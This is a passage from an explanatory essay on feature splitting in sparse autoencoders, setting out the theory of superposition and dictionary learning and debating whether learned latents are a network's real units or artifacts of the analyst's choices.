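# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether learned features are real

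## What sparse autoencoders do and what happens when they are made larger

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list called the dictionary. Many of the items are easy to describe: one is active on Arabic text, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs spread quickly after 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by the workings of its parts. Much of the excitement came from the hope that the dictionary items were those parts. Feature splitting complicates that hope, because when someone trains a longer dictionary on the same network, several narrower items often replace a broad one. The longer dictionary therefore changes some of the shorter one's items as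 well as adding new ones.

### Activations, superposition and directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a list of *n* numbers, called the activation, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A neuron is a single number in this list. Neurons are poor units to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the older vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

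The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property or variable that the network itself represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *n* dimensions, so if there are more than *n* features, some have to overlap, and reading one picks up traces of others. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. If only the first is on, *h* is 1, and if only the second is on, *h* is −1, so a readout that treats positive and negative values separately gets both right. It fails when both are on, because *h* is then 0, the same as when neither is on. If each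 is on independently with probability *p*, both are on with probability *p*², which is tiny for rare features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that the number of features a layer can store and still give access to grows exponentially with its dimensions.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

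All this takes for granted that features are directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where *f*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, each *a* is a direction, and each *z* measures how strongly the matching feature is present. The hypothesis comes in two strengths, which Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, was at pains to separate. The weak form holds that some features are directions, the strong form that all of them are, and that the network's computation runs on nothing else. Plenty of examples support the weak form. The trouble with it, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, is that hardly any result could refute it,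 whereas the strong form already faces counterexamples. Even the wording is unsettled. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the idea that each feature has a one-dimensional direction from the more mathematical idea that representations add and scale as the features do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) settles for calling the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

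### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to recover the terms of that sum from the activations alone. Neither the directions nor the strengths are known in advance, and since there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations would reproduce any single activation. Sparsity makes the problem tractable by limiting the sum to a few terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that activations are sparse combinations of unknown "ground truth network features". The goal was a dictionary containing a near match for every one of those features.

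The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes *m* strengths:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the strengths can be exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the corresponding directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of length one in the same space as *x*. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its strength *z*ᵢ and its decoder direction *d*ᵢ. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this quantity small, on average over a large body of text:

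$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty on activity. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to compensate.

The penalty has a side effect: it pushes down the strength of latents that ought to be active, as well as silencing the rest. The TopK variant avoids this by keeping only the *k* largest values on each input and setting the others to zero:

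$$z(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

It needs no sparsity penalty, and training can concentrate on reconstruction, usually with an extra term to revive latents that have stopped activating.

Training finds the weights, but the analyst chooses the layer, the text, the dictionary size or width *m*, and the sparsity level, which is set either directly through *k* or indirectly through λ. (With a penalty, the analyst measures L0, the number of latents active on a typical input, after training.) Nothing in the equations ties *m* to *M*, the number of features the network has, if there is such a number. Shi and colleagues relay a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features. They also keep the word "latent" for the SAE's units, because it still has to be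 shown that latents match features. The early papers called both "features", which is how "feature splitting" got its name.

### What larger dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues gave the first detailed account of splitting in October 2023. They studied a 512-neuron part of a very small language model, a transformer with one layer, and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations. The SAEs had dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

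Their best-known example concerns base64, a scheme for writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to activate on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together activated on about the same tokens. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text, which the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces in a row. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

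The new latents also had different effects on the model's predictions. The digit latent gave much less support to another digit coming next, which makes sense because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. This effect, and the discovery of an encoded ASCII latent that nobody had been looking for, are decent evidence that the finer latents track something in the activations. They are much weaker evidence that the coarse base64 latent was a mistake, because base64 strings do have something in common, which the small dictionary had captured.

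Bricken and colleagues followed a group of latents for technical writing through the three dictionary sizes. Latents merged as well as split as the dictionaries grew, so the pattern was not a simple tree, though latents in the larger dictionaries were generally more specific. For instance, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose favoured continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one in the largest dictionary favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", many of them packed closely together, and that a small dictionary summarizes this set. They said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

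Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They saw splitting again. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next largest and eleven in the largest.

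The larger dictionaries also had latents for things the smallest had missed. The two larger ones contained a group of latents about earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing in that neighbourhood that looked related. Frequently mentioned chemical elements had latents and rarely mentioned ones mostly lacked them, but larger dictionaries covered more of the rare ones. Templeton and colleagues found a rough rule across elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary has an even chance of containing a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the text is about one over the number of live latents, meaning those that ever activate. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, and it covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

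Making a sparse autoencoder larger therefore adds missing latents and splits existing ones. The additions fit the idea of a fixed inventory of features, since a larger dictionary covers more of it. Splitting is harder to reconcile with that idea because it changes latents that were already in the dictionary. Even a missing latent can mislead, because a combination of other latents may represent the same thing. Templeton and colleagues noted that a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still identify it with one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. The question of whether a combination should have its own latent is clearest in a toy case.

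### Coloured shapes

Suppose a network sees one shape at a time, either a circle, a square or a triangle, coloured red, green or blue. The network represents colour and shape separately, with one direction for each of the six values, so its activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. Smith used this example to question the value of ever larger dictionaries, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) later used it too.

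An SAE can represent these activations with six latents, one for each value, with two active on every input. It can also use nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with one active on every input. The "blue square" latent points halfway between the blue and square directions, and its encoder threshold is high enough that neither blue alone nor square alone activates it. Both dictionaries reproduce all nine activations perfectly.

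The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent code. If the six directions are perpendicular and of length one, the six-latent code represents a blue square with two strengths of 1, for a penalty of 2λ, while the nine-latent code uses a single strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under TopK, the available codes depend on the analyst's settings, because the six-latent code needs *k* to be at least 2 and the nine-latent code needs *m* to be at least 9. With *k* = 2 and *m* = 9, both are possible, and reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one. An analyst who looked only at a well-trained SAE with nine latents might therefore conclude that the network has a unit for blue squares, when by construction it has none.

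The example stipulates the right answer, but nobody can do that for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the list of units depends on a number the analyst picks, in what sense do the units belong to the network?

### Three claims that need separating

Discussions of splitting tend to conflate three sceptical claims: that there is no canonical set of units, that the units are relative to the analyst, and that the units are not causes. Any one could be true without the others.

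Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken down into smaller ones. They moved latents between dictionaries and decomposed the latents themselves, and concluded that SAEs do not find such a set. They say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. A network could still have a canonical set that SAEs miss, as the network in the shapes example does.

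Even if there were no canonical set, it would not follow that the units are up to the analyst. Six latents and nine latents both fit the coloured shapes, but six random directions do not, whatever the analyst's purpose or settings. The activations determine which descriptions work, and the analyst chooses among them. To show that units are relative in a stronger sense, one would have to show that the latents depend mostly on the analyst's choices and little on the network.

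Whether a latent has a causal effect is a separate question, which can be tested by changing the latent's strength in the running network and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose that later layers of the shapes network process colour and shape separately. Adding the "blue square" direction to an activation would still change the output, because it affects the processing of both. A latent can therefore have effects without being one of the network's units. A decomposition of the activations might also be unique and still contain directions that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues therefore treat recovering a direction and showing that the network uses it as separate achievements that need different evidence.

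A unit can have a causal role even if the choice to study it depends on the researcher's purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this to biology, where one researcher treats the firing of a neuron as a basic event and another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both levels are causal, and which one to study depends on what the researcher wants to know.

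There are three competing views on whether learned features are real. The realist view, which Peng and colleagues have turned into a mathematical theory, is that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, and that good dictionaries recover more of them as they grow. The artifact view is that the analyst's choices of method, size and sparsity determine what the latents are. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports this view by deriving both splitting and absorption from the training objective. In absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some of its cases because a narrower one activates instead. The real-patterns view follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them, whether or not anyone has noticed it. On this view, the six-latent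 and nine-latent dictionaries could each capture something real about the same network.

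## The realist view: networks are built from atomic features

Realists about features hold that a network has a definite set of them, which exists before anyone trains an SAE. Much of the early work was based on this idea. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post about the language model Pythia-70M, includes a guess that one part of the model has 8,000 to 16,000 learnable features. Researchers hoped to learn all the atomic features behind a model's behaviour and then pick the desirable ones, such as honesty.

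There is good reason to expect networks to have features of some kind. People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, by its colour, by its location and in hundreds of languages. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a network predicts text better if it uses one representation for all these references, because the next word often depends on which bridge the text is about. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fits this description. It responds to the bridge across languages and in images, and its strongest responses are to that bridge alone. When researchers set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is decent evidence that the network represents the bridge, but not yet that the representation is atomic, because a sum of separate directions for bridges, landmarks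 and San Francisco might produce the same results.

### Two ideas of what the true features are

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover the true features, which are the finest ones that splitting produces. A smaller dictionary would merge features that have similar effects on the network's output. For example, features for full stops in different kinds of text would all predict a space and a capital letter, so their directions would lie close together and a small dictionary would cover them with one latent. If this is right, the exact dictionary size matters little, because a dictionary that is too small still gives a fair summary of the features.

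Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued nearly the opposite. Till defines true features as directions that affect the network's output and are in their most basic form, so that adding two of them does not generally make a third. Suppose a network has one feature for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and one for topology. A small SAE might learn a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger one could learn a latent for "the" in mathematical prose about topology. Training favours such combinations because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two or three. On this account, growing the dictionary produces latents that are less like the atomic features. A larger dictionary may also miss rare features, since a latent for a common combination can lower the loss more than a latent for a rare feature.

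Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also has a problem if we take "unlimited" literally. A commenter on Till's post pointed out that an SAE with unlimited latents and data can reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity by giving every activation its own latent. The resulting dictionary is just a list of the data. So a realist has to explain how a dictionary of features differs from such a list, and why a trained SAE should learn the features instead.

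### A postulate and a uniqueness theorem

Peng and colleagues offered an answer in 2026. Their starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, in the form of a sum of *M* directions *a*, each multiplied by a strength *z*. The sum has to account for the whole activation, as in the strong form of the hypothesis that Smith suspected of being wrong. They postulate that every network activation has this form, with two restrictions. The strengths *z* are never negative, and at most *K* of them are above zero for any one input. The directions must also be spread out enough for the activation to determine the strengths. In symbols, there is a fixed number γ between 0 and 1 such that

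$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

for every vector *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries, where *A* is the matrix with the directions as its columns. To see why this works, suppose two different sets of strengths gave the same activation. Each has at most *K* non-zero entries, so their difference *v* has at most 2*K*, and *Av* would be zero. The inequality forbids that.

The postulate does not mention uniqueness, which makes the first theorem surprising. Imagine a rival dictionary with *m* directions, of which at most *k* are active at once, that also reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same conditions. Theorem 1 concerns rivals that are at least as economical as the original. If the network's features occur in enough different combinations and strengths, then:

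- no rival can have *k* smaller than *K*;
- a rival with *k* = *K* and *m* = *M* is the original dictionary in a different order;
- a rival with *m* smaller than *M* needs *k* to be at least 2*K*.

For instance, if a network had 100,000 features with at most 50 active at once, a dictionary with even one direction fewer would need 100 active latents on some inputs. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries that are larger and no sparser, but these are not more economical. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original dictionary atomic because no equally economical dictionary could replace them.

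The proof is easiest to see with *K* = 2. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary freely, the activations for blue squares fill a wedge of a plane. No finite number of lines can cover a wedge, so a rival with one active latent at a time must fail. A rival with two active latents must have one pair that spans this plane and another that spans the plane for blue circles. The two planes meet along the blue direction. Because the rival's strengths must also be readable from the activation, its two pairs can share that line only by sharing a latent. The rival therefore contains the blue direction, and the same reasoning recovers the others.

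Proving that a smaller rival must double *k* is harder. Peng and colleagues link each atom to the latents that the rival needs to build it. They show that if *k* is below 2*K*, every group of atoms is linked to at least as many latents as there are atoms in the group. Hall's marriage theorem, a classic result about pairing, then implies that each atom can be matched with its own latent, so the rival has at least *M* latents. The researchers proved restricted versions of their theorems by hand and used AI to prove the final ones. They also published computer-checked versions in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The remaining doubts are about whether real networks meet the assumptions.

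### The theorem applied to coloured shapes

The network for coloured shapes has six directions by construction, with two active on every input, so *M* = 6 and *K* = 2. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each coloured shape, reproduces its activations exactly with only one latent active per input, so *k* = 1. Theorem 1 appears to rule out this dictionary because *k* is smaller than *K*. Since the dictionary exists, one of the theorem's conditions must not hold here.

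The example fails the condition on combinations and strengths, which Peng and colleagues call richness. For every set of *K* atoms, the strengths that occur must not all fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With *K* = 2, the pairs of strengths for "blue" and "square" must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. But the example has only one such pair, (1, 1), because blue and square always have strength 1 when they occur together. "Red" and "blue" have no pairs because no shape has two colours. The theorem therefore does not apply to this network and does not rule out the nine-latent code.

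The argument about planes fails here because the strengths are fixed. It would still work if colour and shape varied freely in strength, because it uses only combinations of one colour with one shape. Any dictionary with at most two active latents would then have to contain the six directions, even though red and blue never occur together. This helps the realist view because many features of language exclude each other. For example, a token cannot be both "the" and "of". The theorem as stated requires every combination of features to occur, a condition no language model will ever meet, but some of its conclusions can hold with fewer combinations.

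Features with fixed strengths are a bigger worry. A feature such as "this token is 'the'" could well be either on or off, with little in between. If many features behave like this, another economical set of features may describe the activations just as exactly, so the network's atoms will not be the only candidates. It is also hard to check how much the strengths vary without first knowing the features' directions.

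No real language model satisfies richness when *K* is at least 2. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many inputs, and finitely many points always lie on finitely many lines. This is partly a technicality, since physicists also treat collections of atoms as continuous, but it means Theorem 1 is about an idealized network.

Another gap between the theorem and actual SAEs is that the theorem requires the activation to determine the strengths, while the SAE training loss does not. The nine-latent code meets this requirement at *k* = 1 but not at *k* = 2, because a blue square plus a red circle then gives the same sum as a blue circle plus a red square. The requirement therefore excludes the code at *k* = 2 by definition, but an SAE with nine latents and *k* = 2 could still learn it.

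### Why a small dictionary should contain some atoms

No SAE describes a language model's activations exactly, and probably none is large enough to hold all the features. It is therefore more useful to ask what an undersized, approximate dictionary would contain. Peng and colleagues introduce their answer with a game in which the player invents a small vocabulary for describing everyday scenes, using only a few words for each scene.

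Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk every day from your window. If you wanted to keep your vocabulary small, you might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves an entry in the dictionary and a word in each description. But if you then saw a tree on its own, you would have to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words and an extra entry. If your vocabulary had "tree" and "sidewalk" instead, you would only need to say "tree". Someone who has to describe varied scenes is therefore pushed towards the ordinary words. Peng and colleagues compare this to Swadesh lists, which linguists compile from concepts that nearly every language has a word for, such as "river", "knee" and "to drink".

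Theorem 2, the recovery principle, is the mathematical version. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active. Rank the atoms from most to least common, and let *T*(*m*) be the total of these shares for all atoms after the first *m*. A dictionary of size *m* whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible will then recover every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

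An atom is recovered when some latent's decoder direction points almost the same way as the atom and that latent is active on almost the same inputs. Larger dictionaries recover more of the ranking, starting from the top, and leave less in the tail. *C* does not depend on *m* or *M*.

The proof starts from the fact that keeping only the *m* most common atoms gives a small error. A learned dictionary with a comparable error must do well on most inputs that contain a common atom. Peng and colleagues show that if it does well on the inputs for one set of *K* atoms, then some set of *K* latents spans nearly the same subspace as those atoms. They then isolate each common atom's direction by intersecting the subspaces for different sets that share it, much as the two planes isolated blue.

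This requires that each atom sometimes occur without each of the others. If trees only appeared beside sidewalks, "sidewalktree" would work as a word, and nobody could tell from the scenes that it had two parts. The atoms' strengths must also vary, and *C* grows as they cluster more tightly around fixed values.

Theorem 2 gives a weak guarantee. If the atom of rank *i* has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary a hundred times larger is guaranteed about ten times as many. The constant *C* is a much more serious limitation. For *K* = 32, the lowest sparsity level in Peng and colleagues' main experiments, their proof gives a value of *C* with thousands of digits, so the bound provides no useful guarantee for any realistic dictionary. Peng and colleagues say the bound is not tight, and their SAEs recovered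 far more atoms in simulations. The theorem shows that a small dictionary can recover atoms in principle, but evidence that this happens in practice has to come from experiments.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst has set *k* equal to *K*, which nobody knows for a language model. In simulations with eight active atoms per input, Peng and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 32 and found that the choice mattered but did not have to be exact. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, see less room for error. They found that an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, while one with too many finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents.

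This gives realists an explanation for many of the odd latents in published dictionaries, but it also lets them blame the sparsity level whenever a dictionary fails to show the expected atoms. That excuse would be less worrying if there were an independent way to find the right level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a method that finds the true level in toy models. In language models, the level it finds coincides with the one at which small sets of latents are best at detecting known concepts.

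### Parents, children and molecules

Theorem 2 does not cover hierarchies, which matter most for splitting. In a hierarchy, a narrow feature never occurs without the broad one. If every dog in the data is a pet, for example, "dog" is never active without "pet". Theorem 3 extends the recovery principle to families with one parent and two children. It assumes that whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active, and that each child occurs reasonably often. A large enough dictionary then has one latent for the parent and one for each child, at least in the more common families.

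The theorem guarantees less about these latents than Theorem 2 did. It determines which inputs they are active on, but only partly determines their directions. For example, an activation with strength 1 for "pet" and 2 for "dog" also equals 2 times "pet" plus 2 times a direction made of "dog" minus half of "pet". Both descriptions have two active latents, and each latent is active on exactly the same inputs as its counterpart in the other description. So even if the theory is correct, the direction of a narrow feature may not be a fact about the network in the way that its pattern of activity is.

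Peng and colleagues use what they call a molecular model to explain how this fits with the broad latents that seem to disappear when dictionaries grow. In this model, a molecule is a latent whose direction mixes several atoms. They take "pet" as the parent and "cat" and "dog" as the children, with all strengths equal to 1, and ask what happens when the SAE has one, two or three latents to represent the family.

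| Latents for the family | Decoder directions, before scaling | Active on a cat | Reconstruction of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | the only latent | pet + ½ cat + ½ dog |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | pet + cat | pet + cat |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | pet and cat | pet + cat |

With one latent, the SAE covers all pets but does not distinguish cats from dogs. With two, it reconstructs both animals exactly, but neither latent is active on pets in general. An analyst comparing the two dictionaries would report that a "pet" latent had split into "cat" and "dog". With three latents, the "pet" latent returns. Splitting is therefore a middle stage in this model, and broad latents that disappear from medium-sized dictionaries should return in larger ones. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents, which had three specialized base64 latents in place of a general one, may have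 been at this middle stage.

However, the SAE would gain nothing from the last step in the table's example. Two latents already reconstruct every input with only one active at a time, so a third would double the number of active latents without reducing the error. The third latent becomes useful only when the strengths vary separately. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single latent for "pet + cat" loses an eighth of the activation's squared length on average, while separate latents for "pet" and "cat" lose nothing. The parent's return therefore depends on varying strengths, as the uniqueness of the six directions did in the coloured shapes, and on a sparsity level that allows parent and child to be active together. Dorrell's derivation of splitting from the training objective gives more reason to doubt that a larger dictionary will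 be enough to bring the parent back.

Peng and colleagues also use molecules to explain latents that respond to several loosely related things. They trained SAEs on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and treated the 131,072 latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent was active on texts about mathematical transforms and on a question about the robots in the *Transformers* franchise. Its direction was close to a sum of 17 latents from the largest SAE (cosine similarity 0.975), including latents for the franchise, electrical transformers and the idea of change.

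Such a close match with so few latents is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two dictionaries share structure. But the match doesn't show that the larger one contains the atoms. Peng and colleagues assumed that it does for the sake of illustration, and according to Till, many latents in a large dictionary are combinations. A better test would be whether the same latents persist as the dictionary keeps growing.

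### Whether success shows that features are real

Philosophers have a well-known argument for believing in things nobody can see, such as electrons. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, which would be very unlikely if the theories were far from the truth. Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". On this argument, it is more reasonable to conclude that the theories are roughly true and that electrons exist.

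Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this argument twice. They first treat a trained network as a scientific theory. Networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, which would be miraculous if their internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. So there is something inside a network to discover, which they call its ur-explanation, an idealized account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

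The second application is to the explanations researchers propose. Suppose an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and these activations pass three tests for being representations: they carry information about some property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network process an input as if it had that property when it does not. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such an explanation bore no relation to what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

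I would put the strength of this argument in different places for its two conclusions.

The argument works well against the idea that features are just arbitrary interpretations of the network, since those would not pass tests at every layer. It is much weaker support for the idea that there is a single set of atomic features, because dictionaries of several sizes succeed in similar ways.

Bricken and colleagues found latents at different levels of detail whose effects on the model's predictions made sense. The small dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose. A larger dictionary had one latent for abstract algebra and topology, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely, and another for gravitation and field theory, which made "gauge" and "spacetime" more likely. If an explanation's success shows that the entities in it are real, this applies to the broad latents as well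 as the narrow ones. They may all be real in some sense, but they cannot all belong to a unique list of indivisible units.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument committed the base rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is to begin with. The same mistake is easy to make with dictionaries. Even if the atomic dictionary were certain to succeed, success would be poor evidence of having found it if many other dictionaries succeeded too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data where those features were known in advance. This result is far less encouraging than Peng and colleagues' simulations, and it suggests that recovery depends heavily on how the data are built and how the SAE is trained.

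Few SAE dictionaries meet the argument's premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require success at each layer, and their example of a successful explanation is an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic. They acknowledge that some other explanations do worse, noticeably changing the network's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. They also accept that an SAE assumes, among other things, that features are sparse and linear, and that the best explanation depends on how much precision the researcher needs. These points are compatible with realism about the network, but they make it harder to infer from a successful dictionary that its latents are the network's own units.

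A realist can answer the point about dictionary sizes with the recovery principle. If small dictionaries contain the most common atoms, along with molecules that mix the others, they should work reasonably well too. Success at several sizes is therefore compatible with atoms, but also with other views. The atomic theory's riskier predictions are more useful for deciding between them: many latents should persist in every larger dictionary, SAEs trained on different data should share latents, and lost parents should return. Peng and colleagues tested all three predictions on two embedding models, with broadly favourable results.

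## The artifact view: the units depend on the analyst's choices

A dictionary of 512 latents trained on Bricken and colleagues' small model has one latent for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 has three. Sceptics argue that if the analyst's choice of dictionary size changes the list of units, the list reflects the method more than the network.

### The argument from splitting

This reasoning needs more steps than it seems to. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

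1. SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same network, have different latents.
2. Nothing about the network makes some of these latents right and the others wrong. (Realists deny this.)
3. The latents cannot all be right, because a network has only one correct decomposition. (The real-patterns view denies this.)
4. Therefore none of the latents are the network's own units, and they owe their identity to the analyst's choices.

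Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although realists think the differences are smaller than they look. Realists dispute premise 2. According to the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, the network does determine that some latents are correct, and an analyst can recognize these because they reappear in every larger dictionary.

Williams and colleagues reject premise 3. They think splitting seems like a problem only if you assume a "One True Decomposition". They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the network does.

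To conclude that the network has no units of its own, we would also have to assume that an SAE would have found such units if they existed. There is good evidence against that assumption. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, using ten combinations of settings. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. Recovery required a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the true feature, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The closest latent typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7. All of these SAEs had misleading latents even though there were real features to find. Dorrell similarly argues that splitting is probably no evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since the training objective would split them anyway.

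So the argument supports at most a conclusion about SAEs. Even that conclusion depends on how much the latents change with SAE size and on whether anything identifies some of them as correct.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues made the first systematic study of how SAEs change with size. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304.

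When a larger dictionary has a latent that a smaller one lacks, the latent might carry new information or be a finer version of something the smaller dictionary already covers. Leask and colleagues separated these cases with a method they call SAE stitching. They copied a single latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one, changed nothing else, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied missing information, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now adds it twice, so they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

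Trying every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they matched each latent in the larger SAE to the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. Latents whose best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error, and latents with closer matches mostly increased it, so they used 0.7 as the cutoff.

By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no close match in the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so they captured information it was missing. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the second-smallest SAE.

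A realist expects small dictionaries to be incomplete, so missing latents are not a problem for realism. The reconstruction latents are harder to explain. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries whenever their similarity was above the cutoff, then swapped whole groups of linked latents. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionary was representing similar information with more latents but fewer active at once. In some groups, several narrow latents replaced one broad latent, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary was close to several latents from the smaller one and seemed to combine them, as one would expect if the larger dictionary were learning latents like "blue square".

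However, the cutoff is somewhat questionable. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions, then "blue square" has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with each, which only just counts as a match. A latent for "large blue square" that combined three perpendicular directions equally would score 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Some of the 657 latents could be such combinations, although the drop in error shows that many are not. Leask and colleagues also had to lower the cutoff to 0.4 when they repeated the experiment on two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

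Analysts can also compare latents by direction or by activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that how similar two latents are in direction doesn't limit how similar they are in activity, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. Leask and colleagues had earlier compared the two measures for their two smallest SAEs and found that they agreed well among latents with fairly similar directions.

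Splitting is the case where agreement is hardest to count on. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealized split, in which several narrow latents keep the direction of a broad one and divide its inputs between them. Each narrow latent matches the broad one perfectly in direction. Its similarity in activity is

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

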